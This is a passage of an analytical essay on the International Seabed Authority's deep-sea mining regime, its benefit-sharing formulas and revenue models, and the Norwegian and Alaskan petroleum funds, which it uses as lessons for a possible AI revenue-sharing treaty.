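Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the draft treaty after he became president in 1981, and in January 1982 he published a list of demands. His main concern was control. Under the draft, the ISA could refuse a mine that met every other condition because the nickel ceiling was full. American companies would have to sell technology to a competitor. The United States would pay for about a quarter of the Enterprise's first mine but could not on its own block most decisions of the ISA's 36-member Council. About 20 years after mining began, three-quarters of the member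 states could change the rules even for states that had voted no. Reagan also objected that liberation movements might receive some of the money.

His demands did not mention the payment rates directly, but he did complain that the treaty would deter mining, which high rates could do. Developing countries had a reasonable answer to the complaint about control. Only a few companies from a few rich countries had the technology, so equal licences would have let those countries take the best sites. Countries without an AI industry would be in much the same position if a treaty gave them only the right to compete.

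The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against the treaty in April 1982. In the same vote, 130 countries were in favour and 17 abstained, including Britain and West Germany.

The United States could refuse because it had another way to mine. In 1980, Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies in international waters. Congress meant the act to last only until a treaty replaced it, and included a tax of about 0.75 percent of the metals' value, to be shared with other countries under that treaty. The tax expired in 1990 without raising any money, because nobody had mined anything.

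### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By late 1993, 60 states, almost all of them developing countries, had ratified UNCLOS, enough to bring it into force a year later. Without the industrial states, the ISA would have had few members able to pay its budget or to mine. Low metal prices had also made seabed mining look much less urgent, and many governments had lost faith in state-owned companies. On 28 July 1994, the UN General Assembly (1994) adopted an Agreement that rewrote much of Part XI before UNCLOS took effect. Where the two texts conflict, the Agreement prevails.

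| | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Paired sites | The ISA reserves one of each pair | Still in force, but the company that gave up a site has first refusal on a joint venture there |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures |
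| Production | A ceiling on nickel | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | Rates within the range that mines on land pay |
| Later changes to the regime | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest | No such power |
| Land-based producers | A system of compensation | Help only from contractors' payments and donations |

The common heritage principle survived, as did the ban on national claims and the duty to share the proceeds equitably, but the proceeds were likely to be smaller. The ISA can no longer charge more than governments charge for similar mines on land, however rich the nodules turn out to be. It can apply new rates to an existing contract only if the contractor agrees. This protects companies from the obsolescing bargain, but it would also let early contractors keep most of an unexpected windfall. Because nobody knows how large AI profits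 will be, a similar promise to AI companies could sacrifice a lot of shared revenue.

The Agreement also gave industrial states much more voting power. The Council has four large consumers of the metals, four large investors in seabed mining, four large exporters, six developing states with special interests and 18 members chosen for geographical balance. When members can't reach consensus, most decisions on important matters need a two-thirds majority and fail if a majority of any "chamber" opposes them. The consumers, investors and exporters each form one chamber, so three large investors can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The developing states in the last two groups form a fourth, much larger chamber, so they need many more votes to block a decision.

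Approving a mine is easier than rejecting one. If the ISA's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends an application, the Council can turn it down only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of every chamber.

The United States can have a seat among the consumers if it joins, because one is reserved for the country that had the largest economy in 1994. It would also get a seat on the Finance Committee, which for now must include the five largest contributors to the budget. The ISA needs this committee's recommendation before it can decide how to share money, and the committee decides substantive matters by consensus. As a member, the United States could therefore have blocked any sharing plan it disliked.

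The other large industrial states joined. The United States signed the Agreement and took part in the ISA as a provisional member until 1998, but the Senate never voted on ratification. Its Foreign Relations Committee recommended joining in 2004 and 2007. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Some still objected to paying any royalties to an international body. The ISA has kept a seat available for the United States. In July 2026 its members elected Italy to the consumer group on the understanding that Italy would give up the place if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

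Developing countries gave up most of what they had won in 1982, and in return nearly every industrial state joined except the United States, the one they most wanted. Perhaps no treaty could have brought it in, since 34 senators can block a treaty even when a president has negotiated its terms. The concessions still made the regime close to universal, and the ISA now has more than 170 members.

The Enterprise fared badly under the bargain. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde (2016) called its future uncertain, and ten years later it has an interim director-general but has not opened a mine. Developing countries can use the reserved sites without it, but they need someone to pay for the work. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, each sponsor a company that explores reserved sites, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wholly owns both. The rule was meant to help developing countries become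 miners themselves, but so far these two have only sponsored a foreign firm's subsidiaries.

### The mining code and the two-year rule

The ISA adopted rules for exploration between 2000 and 2012, but it has none for commercial mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company plans to apply for a commercial contract can ask the Council to finish these rules, known as the mining code, within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application using the treaty and whatever rules exist. Some lawyers read this as an order to approve, while others think that a duty to consider an application must include the freedom to reject it.

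Nauru used the two-year rule in June 2021 on behalf of its sponsored company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. The Council then aimed for 2025 and missed that target too. The Metals Company had planned to apply to the ISA in June 2025, which would have tested the disputed wording, but it turned to the United States instead.

At the July 2026 session, delegates worked from the third revision of a draft code. They made progress on protecting whistleblowers and on how to tell who really controls a contractor. They disagreed about how to price environmental damage and could not settle how to elect the commission that would study how seabed mining affects countries that mine on land. The session ended without a code. The Assembly, in which every member has a seat, next meets in July 2027.

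By the end of the session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, up from about 40 in December 2025. They make up only about a quarter of the membership, but UNCLOS requires the Council to adopt the code by consensus, so a single Council member can delay it. Exploration has continued despite the campaign. At the same session, the Council extended three exploration contracts, including NORI's.

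Supporters of mining can point to the treaty, which lists developing the Area's resources among its aims. The common heritage produces no income to share if nobody may use it. The Metals Company (2026) adds that states and companies invested in research and technology trials because they expected predictable, fairly applied rules. Many contractors now spend much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of a mining code. The metals are useful for batteries and weapons, and importing countries worry about relying on a few suppliers. Mining on land also destroys forests and displaces people, so leaving the nodules alone has drawbacks too. For a country as small as Nauru, sponsoring a mine is one of few ways to earn substantial revenue.

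Opponents reply that nobody knows how much damage commercial mining would do, and that some of it would be permanent on any human timescale. Nodules take millions of years to form, and some animals live on them. In trials, the number and variety of seabed animals fell steeply after a disturbance. Opponents also doubt the money would justify the risk, since land-based producers could lose more than the ISA collects.

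I think that last objection is especially awkward for a regime that exists to benefit poor countries, because some of those producers are poor.

Much of the disagreement is about the consequences of waiting. Because a mined seabed won't recover soon and a pause can end whenever the science improves, there is a strong argument for waiting if everyone waits. But if companies can mine under American law in the meantime, a pause at the ISA may only mean that mining begins under rules with no duty to share. China made a similar point in July, when it called agreement on the code the most effective response to unilateral mining.

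### Whether sharing rules must come first

The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that even with a finished mining code, the ISA cannot lawfully approve mining until it has rules for sharing the proceeds, according to the news article *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. Besides the ISA's duty to share, UNCLOS requires that mining benefit humankind as a whole. Jaeckel and van Doorn say states cannot judge whether a mine would meet that requirement without sharing rules. The Council can apply a mining code provisionally before the Assembly approves it, but sharing rules cannot apply until the Assembly has approved them.

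No court has decided whether the ISA can approve a mine before it writes the rules for sharing the benefits. Mining companies and some states think the mining code alone would be enough, and the treaty gives them some support. The duty to share applies to benefits "derived from activities in the Area", and there are none until a mine earns money, so the ISA could arguably approve a mine first and write the sharing rules before the first payment. The two-year rule also requires the Council to deal with applications even when the code is unfinished, and the 1994 Agreement prevails over Part XI in a conflict. But the two-year rule concerns the mining code and doesn't cancel the separate duty to share.

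The practical case for settling the sharing rules first is stronger than the legal one. Before mining starts, the states that want it need the agreement of states that mainly want a share. Once it has started, the states that wanted mining have little reason to hurry to agree on sharing. Costa Rica, Brazil, Indonesia and several others asked in July 2026 for a sharing mechanism before any mining, but work on one is at an early stage. The Finance Committee produced its first draft framework only in 2024, and members still disagree about whether to pay governments directly or put the money in a Common Heritage Fund.

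### The American route

On 24 April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining under the 1980 act, including in international waters. He wanted a secure supply of minerals and less dependence on rival countries. He also asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, but neither the executive order nor the act requires a company to pay other countries anything.

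The United States holds that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it, and that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Most other governments answer that the ban on claiming the Area has become customary law, which binds everyone, and they can cite the American vote for the 1970 declaration. ISA members unanimously reaffirmed in July 2026 that only the ISA may regulate mining there.

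The Metals Company's American subsidiary has two sets of plans for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. News reports can make both sound more advanced than they are. Edison Group's *The Metals Company* distinguishes them by area. In the first, USA-B, the company has applied only for a licence to explore. NOAA has certified that application, which lets the review continue but does not grant the licence. Environmental groups sued on 30 September 2026, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA withheld documents the public should have seen.

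In the second area, USA-A, the company wants both an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, which would let it mine. It applied in January 2026, and NOAA later found the application fully compliant with the act. That finding isn't an approval either. NOAA still had to certify the application, publish a draft environmental impact statement for comment and make a final decision, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery*.

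The company once expected this to take until early 2027. On 9 November it said NOAA would probably decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had been reported as of 5 December.

The exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026, by contrast, cover federal waters, where the United States controls the seabed and owes other countries no share. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports a bid of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

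The applications in international waters threaten what developing countries kept in 1994. They cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA has reserved for the Enterprise, an area almost the size of Austria. They also overlap substantially with the areas that NORI and its Tongan sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), hold under ISA contracts. The Metals Company could therefore keep its place in the international regime while asking the United States for permission to mine much of the same seabed.

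### The inquiry and the tribunal

In July 2025, the ISA's Council asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts. The ISA's secretary-general wrote to 21 contractors in January 2026, and all of them reported no problem, though two called the request unlawful. In March 2026, the ISA asked NORI and TOML specifically whether they had directly or indirectly helped anyone take resources outside the UNCLOS system, and whether they had shared data from their ISA contracts. Greenpeace says the American applications drew on data that NORI and TOML collected under those contracts.

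On 5 June, NORI and TOML sued the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that handles disputes over the Area. They complained that the ISA had named them without giving them a hearing or explaining what they might have done wrong. They asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and keep it from affecting NORI's request for a contract extension.

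In its orders of 18 July 2026, the Chamber refused to suspend the inquiry but unanimously told the ISA to follow due process and give the companies enough information to answer its questions. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) explains that the Chamber may check whether the ISA has acted fairly but will not judge how the ISA uses its discretion. The orders are temporary and don't settle whether either company broke its contract.

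The Metals Company welcomed the order's protection of its subsidiaries' rights, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) stressed that the inquiry would continue. A few days later, the Council gave NORI a five-year extension. TOML's contract expires in January 2027. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson has called the lawsuits a "distraction tactic". Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, replies that a unanimous ruling makes it hard to dismiss them as frivolous, though she thinks they also give the company leverage. That seems right, since a company can have a fair complaint about procedure and also benefit from the delay.

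The ISA may yet find that NORI and TOML helped their American sister company, and could then suspend or end their contracts for serious, persistent and wilful violations. It would first have to show that the two share responsibility for the sister company's actions, because the law normally treats each company as separate. Either penalty would hurt The Metals Company less if it already had an American permit.

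The ISA has no direct power over the United States, so it has to work through its members. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area other than under the treaty's rules, and Article 139 makes them responsible for their own companies. A legal opinion for Greenpeace (2026) argues that the Netherlands must therefore act to keep Dutch-controlled companies out of such mining, particularly Allseas, the offshore contractor whose ship The Metals Company uses. South Korea, which sits on the ISA's Council, faces a similar question because Korea Zinc invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company in 2025 and could refine its metals.

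If enough ISA members closed their ports, refineries and markets to metals mined under an American permit, the permit would be worth much less. An AI treaty without the United States would have to rely on the same kind of pressure through its members' control of their own companies and markets. But members have to be willing to use it. In July 2026, ISA members could not even agree to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the treaty, and postponed the question until 2027.

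## Revenue models: what seabed mining would pay each country

The ISA has never collected a royalty, so every estimate of what a country would receive comes from a model. Modellers estimate what mine operators would sell and what they would owe the ISA, subtract what the ISA has to spend before it shares anything, and divide the rest among countries with a formula. ISA members have not settled the rules for any of these steps.

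### The MIT model and the royalty

Most estimates start from a model that Kirchain and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the ISA in 2019. It calculates the yearly cash flow of a single nodule mine by multiplying the metal recovered by an assumed price, then subtracting the cost of building and running the mine and the payments to the ISA. It discounts cash flow from later years. A modeller can raise the royalty and see when the return becomes too low for anyone to build the mine.

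Later estimates use a royalty of 2 percent of the metals' gross value for the first five years of production and 6 percent after that. A mine at full output would produce 3 million dry tonnes of nodules a year, worth roughly $890 a tonne, so the ISA would get about $18 a tonne at first and $53 later. The rates would have been 5 percent and then 12 percent under the royalty-only option in the 1982 treaty text.

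Starting with a low royalty rate and raising it later helps the company more than it hurts the ISA, provided the ISA discounts the future less. If investors discount the future at 15 percent a year, a dollar of royalty costs them 87 cents in today's money if paid after one year, but only 25 cents if paid after ten. If the ISA discounts at 3 percent, those payments are worth 97 and 74 cents to it. But a mine may close before the higher rate has brought in much.

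Some researchers object to setting payments by working backwards from the return that investors want. RNRF's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism for Deep Seabed Mining* describes a policy brief from the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies, which criticised the payment talks for putting mining ahead of fair compensation for the lost resources. If humankind owns the nodules, it could charge what they are worth and leave them on the seabed until a company can pay that. But a price that no company will pay raises no revenue, so waiting only makes sense if the nodules will be worth more later or if leaving them alone has value in itself.

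### The equalization measure

Contractors also owe tax to the states that sponsor them, and the rates vary widely. A private company might owe a quarter of its profit, while a state-owned competitor owes nothing. The equalization measure would charge lightly taxed contractors more, so that competitors bear similar costs. If the ISA set a floor of 25 percent of profit, a contractor that made $400 million and paid its sponsor $40 million in tax would owe the ISA another $60 million.

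The ISA might not receive much of this. Since the contractor has to pay the $100 million anyway, its sponsor could raise its own tax to 25 percent and collect that money itself without making the mine less attractive. The measure would then usefully stop states from competing to offer low taxes, but the money would go to a few sponsors and not to humankind.

The Council agreed to the measure in principle in March 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement of the President on the work of the Council* (2026) records only "broad support" for applying it from the start of commercial production. Some delegations wanted to keep an exemption for the Enterprise. At the same session, several delegations reserved their position on a charge for environmental costs. None of this is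 binding until the ISA adopts a mining code.

### The order of payment

Under Article 173 of UNCLOS, the administrative expenses of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) are "a first call" on its funds. The ISA may share the rest among members, use it to finance the Enterprise, or compensate developing countries that lose income because of seabed mining. The article lists sharing first but doesn't rank the three uses. However, the ISA's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, usually called Technical Study 31, treats sharing as what remains after the other deductions. The Finance Committee's proposals now follow the same order: administration, the Enterprise, compensation, and then sharing.

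Members currently pay most of the ISA's administrative costs, on a scale adapted from the United Nations budget scale. Royalties would gradually replace these contributions, so the first countries to benefit would be the largest contributors, which are mainly large economies. Wilde and colleagues, whose 2023 paper applied the MIT model to two mines, put the cost to be covered at $13 million a year, the gap between the ISA's budget and its income from exploration fees in 2022. This figure is probably too low, because the ISA will need inspectors and many more staff once mining starts.

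The Enterprise may get nothing. States have had no duty to finance its mines since the 1994 Agreement, and both the International Seabed Authority and Wilde and colleagues leave it out of their calculations.

Compensation is the largest deduction and the least certain. The Council has to decide how much to put in a fund for developing countries whose export earnings or economies are seriously harmed by seabed mining. Wilde and colleagues assume the fund will receive a quarter of the ISA's mining revenue. They reason that even two mines could lower the price of manganese significantly and that countries with mines on land have political influence at the ISA. A fixed share is convenient for a model but ill-suited to compensating for damage, because if the ISA halved its royalty, the compensation would also halve, although the countries concerned would lose at least as much as before.

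Some members might also want their past contributions back. They paid $144 million between 1998 and 2020, and without a refund, a country that joined only when the royalties began would benefit from an institution that others had paid for. Wilde and colleagues reject refunds because UNCLOS doesn't clearly provide for them and they would leave less for humankind as a whole.

### Dividing the rest between countries

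The Finance Committee asked for suggested sharing criteria in 2018, and the economist Dale Squires of the University of California, San Diego, led the work. Technical Study 31 compares three. Like the scale for UN contributions, all of them use population and income per person. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) summarises the results and sets out the version that came out best:

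S_i = √(P_i × (G / G_i)^η) ÷ Σ_j √(P_j × (G / G_j)^η)

S_i is the country's share of the money and P_i is its share of the members' total population. G_i is its national income per person, and G is the average across members. The denominator adds up the same calculation for every member so the shares come to 100 percent. The parameter η, called inequality aversion, sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries; when it is zero, income doesn't affect a country's share.

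At η = 1, a country gets 41 percent more than another if it has twice the population or half the income per person, because the square root of 2 is 1.41. India has about 16.4 times as many people as the Democratic Republic of Congo and 3.83 times the income per person, so its share should be about 2.1 times as large (√(16.4 ÷ 3.83)). This matches their shares of 7.23 and 3.50 percent.

The simplest of the three formulae leaves out the square root. The table shows how much difference that makes.

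| Country | Share of population | Income per person | Share of money with the square root | Share of money without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 7.23% | 27.72% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 3.34% | 5.90% |
| DR Congo | 1.25% | $500 | 3.50% | about 6.5% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 3.19% | 5.41% |

The last column of the International Seabed Authority's brief lists 0.10 percent for DR Congo. This must be a misprint, since the formula gives about 6.5 percent.

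Without the square root, each person in Somalia would get about 18 times as much as each person in India, which matches the difference in their incomes. With it, the ratio is about 40, because the square root also favours countries with few people. If a country split into two equal halves, together they would get 41 percent more. This is easier to defend if the nodules belong to states, which each have one vote in the Assembly, than if they belong to people. The International Seabed Authority preferred this formula because it produced the most equal distribution among states, but that test favours any formula that shrinks the gap between large and small states.

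A higher η doesn't help all poor countries. At η = 2, Somalia's share would be almost twice India's, even though India has more than 90 times Somalia's population. The very poorest countries would receive so much that more members would lose from the change than gain.

In April 2025, Squires proposed a more complicated formula to the Finance Committee. It multiplies population share by two other numbers and takes the cube root of the result. One is a UN index of how vulnerable a country is to outside shocks. The other is meant to compensate countries for the part of their poverty that comes from circumstances they can't control. That part is hard to separate from the rest, and people will disagree about, for example, whether a badly run government is a circumstance or a choice.

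### Six mines

The most detailed country estimates come from *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, by Harvey Mpoto Bombaka, a lawyer, and Ben Tippet, an economist. Greenpeace International, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned the study and published it in February 2026. Bombaka and Tippet conclude that states should stop mining from going ahead. Their revenue figures are still easy to check, because they multiply the two-mine case from Wilde and colleagues by three and apply their own version of the 2025 formula.

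In their scenario, three mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031. Amounts are in millions of 2018 dollars a year.

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalty to the ISA | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Compensation (25% of royalty) | 28 | 126 | 241 |
| Administration | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Left to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |

The study's annex correctly gives the compensation for 2031–2035 as $126 million. The main text mistakenly gives it as $365 million, which is the amount left to share. The dates also look too early, since the ISA still has no mining code.

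At full output, the $709 million comes to about nine cents a year for each person in the world. Nigeria would get 2.7 percent, or about $19 million, which is eight cents per Nigerian. Zambia's $2.8 million would equal 0.014 percent of its economy. The Marshall Islands would receive $111,000, while foreign fleets pay it about $31 million a year for access to its tuna. Countries that sponsor mines could earn more, because these estimates leave out any taxes and fees they collect.

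The country shares are less reliable than the total. Squires wanted to move money towards poorer countries, but Bombaka and Tippet's version seems to do the opposite. They predict each country's income from its circumstances, such as life expectancy and access to electricity, and give more to countries with a higher predicted income. Brazil gets 3.3 percent, more than Nigeria, although Brazil is richer and has fewer people. South Africa gets slightly more than DR Congo.

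The 2022 formula gives very different results for the poorest countries. DR Congo would receive about $25 million instead of $9 million, and Somalia about $23 million instead of $2.4 million. That is still only 23 cents per person in DR Congo and a little over a dollar in Somalia, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion that most people would get very little.

The study's comparison between the ISA and the mining companies is weaker. Companies would keep 94 percent of the revenue at full output, or $15.1 billion a year, but this is before they pay for ships, equipment, fuel, processing and capital. Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge this, and say that nobody can estimate the profit reliably from public information. The 94 percent figure therefore doesn't show how the rent would be divided. If costs and a normal return take 85 percent of revenue, the rent is 15 percent and a 6 percent royalty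 captures two-fifths of it. If they take 95 percent, the royalty is larger than the rent, so no company would build the mine.

Bombaka and Tippet also cite studies that doubt whether nodule mining can be profitable at current prices. Those doubts may well be right, but they are hard to reconcile with the complaint that companies would capture the rent, because mines that barely break even produce hardly any rent for companies to capture or for the ISA to share.

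### Changing the royalty and the number of mines

The amount left to share follows from a short calculation. With r for the royalty rate and n for the number of mines at full output, each selling $2,675 million of metals a year, it is:

Money to share = 0.75 × r × 2,675 × n − 13

The table shows the result in millions of 2018 dollars a year. Thirty mines would be nearly one for every exploration contract now in force.

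| Mines | 2% royalty | 6% royalty | 12% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 228 | 469 |
| 6 | 228 | 709 | 1,432 |
| 12 | 469 | 1,432 | 2,876 |
| 30 | 1,191 | 3,598 | 7,210 |

Even with 30 mines and a 12 percent royalty, Nigeria would get only about 84 cents per person. That case is also very unlikely, because the calculation treats prices and the number of mines as fixed. If 12 mines lowered metal prices by 30 percent, the ISA would have about $1 billion to share instead of $1.4 billion, and countries with mines on land would need more compensation. If a 12 percent royalty deterred half of the six planned mines, the ISA would collect the same amount as it would from all six at 6 percent.

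The equalization measure could matter more than either change. Bombaka and Tippet leave it out and say it would not alter the order of magnitude. If the six mines together made $3 billion a year in profit and paid no tax at home, a 25 percent floor would bring the ISA an extra $750 million and nearly double its income. Nigerians would then get about 15 cents each instead of eight. Bombaka and Tippet are right about the order of magnitude, but they should have given more attention to a measure that might nearly double the payments.

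The payments are small mainly because the industry is small. All the metal from six mines would sell for about $2 a year per person in the world, before costs. That is roughly $20 billion a year in 2025 prices, whereas NVIDIA reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. A levy on AI could therefore raise far more at the same rate, but it would need the same decisions about deductions and shares.

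### Cash or a Common Heritage Fund

Because the sums are so small, the Finance Committee has proposed putting them in a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay mainly for research, training and other projects. In July 2025, the Assembly asked for a detailed plan but called the fund only "one of the possible ways" to share revenue. The consultant Charles Cooper wrote the plan, *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, which says the fund could replace cash payments or exist alongside them.

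His fund would have two parts. The first would set a maximum amount for each member country, based on its population, income and vulnerability, and a country would have to submit an acceptable proposal to receive any money. A fifth of this part would go to especially promising projects. The second part would pay for national and regional centres for training and marine research.

The case for a fund is that small sums achieve more when pooled. Tuvalu's share of the six-mine revenue would be $52,000 a year, which might pay a couple of officials, whereas $709 million could pay for a large programme of deep-sea research that every country could use. UN officials warned in 1971 that early payments to every government would be too small to matter. A fund could also invest some of the money and keep paying out after the mines close, which suits a resource that also belongs to future generations.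 Some delegations would go beyond deep-sea research and spend the money on climate change or infectious diseases.

The main objection to a fund is that countries would lose their direct claim to the money. A formula that paid cash would give Chad a known share, which it could spend on schools. To get money from a fund, Chad would have to propose a project that the fund's managers like, and a landlocked country may have little use for deep-sea research. Governments with experienced scientists and grant writers would probably do best. Cooper's plan includes up to $15,000 to help each applicant prepare, but that is more than a quarter of what Tuvalu would be due in a year under a formula.

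Bombaka and Tippet add that some of the projects could help the mining industry, for example by collecting environmental data or training regulators. Cooper would bar the fund from paying for anything that contractors have to do themselves, which partly addresses this concern. Bombaka and Tippet also object that neither the fund nor the cash formulae guarantee any country a minimum payment. But a minimum would be hard to guarantee when nobody knows whether there will be any revenue.

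Pacific island states already use a compromise under their 1987 fishing treaty with the United States. Of the revenue, 15 percent goes into a project fund that the states own equally, and each decides how to use its share. The states receive the other 85 percent according to where the fish were caught. This arrangement shows that states can pool money without giving up their claims to it, although the International Seabed Authority mentions it only as a way to help developing countries attend its meetings.

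## Operating records of national petroleum funds

The ISA has only forecasts of what it would collect and share, but national petroleum funds have years of accounts. Norway, Alaska, Timor-Leste and Chad all began by promising to save some of their oil money. Norway and Alaska still have their savings, Timor-Leste is running its fund down, and Chad abolished its fund a little over two years after it began exporting oil.

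### Norway

Norway's 78 percent rate on oil and gas profits combines two taxes, according to *The petroleum tax system*, an official guide from Norwegian Petroleum. The ordinary company tax takes 22 percent of profit, and a special tax takes 71.8 percent of what is left. On a profit of 100, a company pays 22 in company tax and 56 in special tax.

The state also bears most of the losses. If a company with other income in Norway spends 100 on a dry well, its tax bill falls by 78. If it has no income to tax, the government refunds the special tax part of the loss the next year. The company in the earlier dry-well example would therefore have little reason not to drill. Companies can deduct an investment from the special tax in the year they make it, but must spread the deduction over six years for the company tax. Norway no longer charges royalties. To stop companies from avoiding tax by selling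 oil cheaply to their affiliates, a government council can set the price they must use in their tax returns.

Parliament has not always kept the tax neutral. When oil demand collapsed in 2020, Parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124 from the income subject to the special tax for every 100 they invested. At the rates then in force, the state bore about 91 percent of the cost of a new project but took 78 percent of the income. A company could therefore profit from some projects that would have lost money before tax. The concession also covered later spending on projects if companies submitted the plans by the end of 2022.

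Besides taxing oil companies, the Norwegian state owns stakes in many fields and pipelines, paying a share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. It also collects dividends from Equinor, the country's largest oil company, of which it owns 67 percent. Taxes are the largest source of its petroleum revenue, at an estimated NOK 374 billion in 2025, or about $39 billion at the October 2026 exchange rate.

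Norway's government puts all its net petroleum income into the fund, and parliament then transfers back enough to cover the spending that other revenue doesn't. Under a guideline from 2001, these transfers should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government put that return at 4 percent until 2017 and has used 3 percent since. The government may exceed the guideline in a recession and should stay below it in a boom. The constitution requires none of this, so a majority in parliament could abandon the guideline in the next budget.

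So far Norway's parties have mostly argued over amounts within the country's oil spending rule. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports that the parties behind the budget agreed in November to add 7.4 billion, an increase of only 1.2 percent. The total is about 2.8 percent of the fund.

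Norway's oil fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026, after losing NOK 670 billion in three months, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts its value at about $2.3 trillion, down from roughly $2.4 trillion in August. Investment returns now affect the fund's size far more than oil does. In the first half of 2026, the fund earned NOK 1,753 billion on its investments and received NOK 89 billion in new money, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026).

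This success has made Norway dependent on financial markets. The fund's return covers about a quarter of the national budget, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026) asks whether three decades of growth were "a historical exception, not the norm". If the fund lost a third of its value, the 3 percent spending guideline would amount to about NOK 440 billion, 175 billion less than the plan for 2027. Parliament could adjust over several years, but it would eventually have to raise taxes, cut spending or give up the guideline, a choice it has never faced on such a scale.

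### Alaska

Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields and charges companies a royalty, usually an eighth of the oil's value. It also taxes production, property and company profits. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 requires the state to put at least 25 percent of the royalties and other lease income into the Permanent Fund. The state can spend the taxes and the rest of the royalties immediately.

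Alaska's constitution allows the state to invest the Permanent Fund's principal but not to spend it. Changing that would take two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The fund's realised earnings go into a separate account, the Earnings Reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. In Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Release the 2025 Annual Report* (2025), the fund's trustees call for merging the two accounts.

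Alaska's legislators originally wanted to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers, and since then all eligible residents have received equal payments. Under a formula it no longer uses, the state paid out roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the earnings to balance the budget.

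That opposition did not protect the dividend after the oil price fell in 2014. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it. The state supreme court then ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like any other spending, even though a law set a formula for it. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the old formula unaffordable, and politicians now choose the amount during budget negotiations.

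A 2018 law limits how much the legislature can withdraw from the Alaska Permanent Fund each year, but not how it divides the money between dividends and public services. The limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad year in the markets. If the fund is worth $80 billion in four of those years and $60 billion in the fifth, the state can withdraw $3.8 billion, compared with $3 billion if the limit depended on the bad year alone. The money must also be available in the Earnings Reserve, so after several bad years the state might be unable to withdraw the full 5 percent even if the fund still held tens of billions of dollars.

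Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and more than 60 percent of its general budget comes from the yearly withdrawal from its Permanent Fund, according to the Juneau Independent. Raising the dividend by $100 per resident takes about $69 million from that budget.

The split varies widely from year to year. In 2021, Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted a dividend of $2,350, but negotiators settled on $1,100, which kept the withdrawal within the 2018 limit, according to Alaska Public Media's *This year's Alaska Permanent Fund dividends would be $1,100 under budget compromise* (2021). Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024) reports that negotiators gave 25 percent of the withdrawal to dividends in 2024. The final payment was $1,702, including $298 for energy costs. In the 2026 fiscal year, the Alaska Legislature budgeted 18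 percent of the withdrawal for dividends ($685 million of $3.8 billion), which paid for the $1,000 dividend of 2025.

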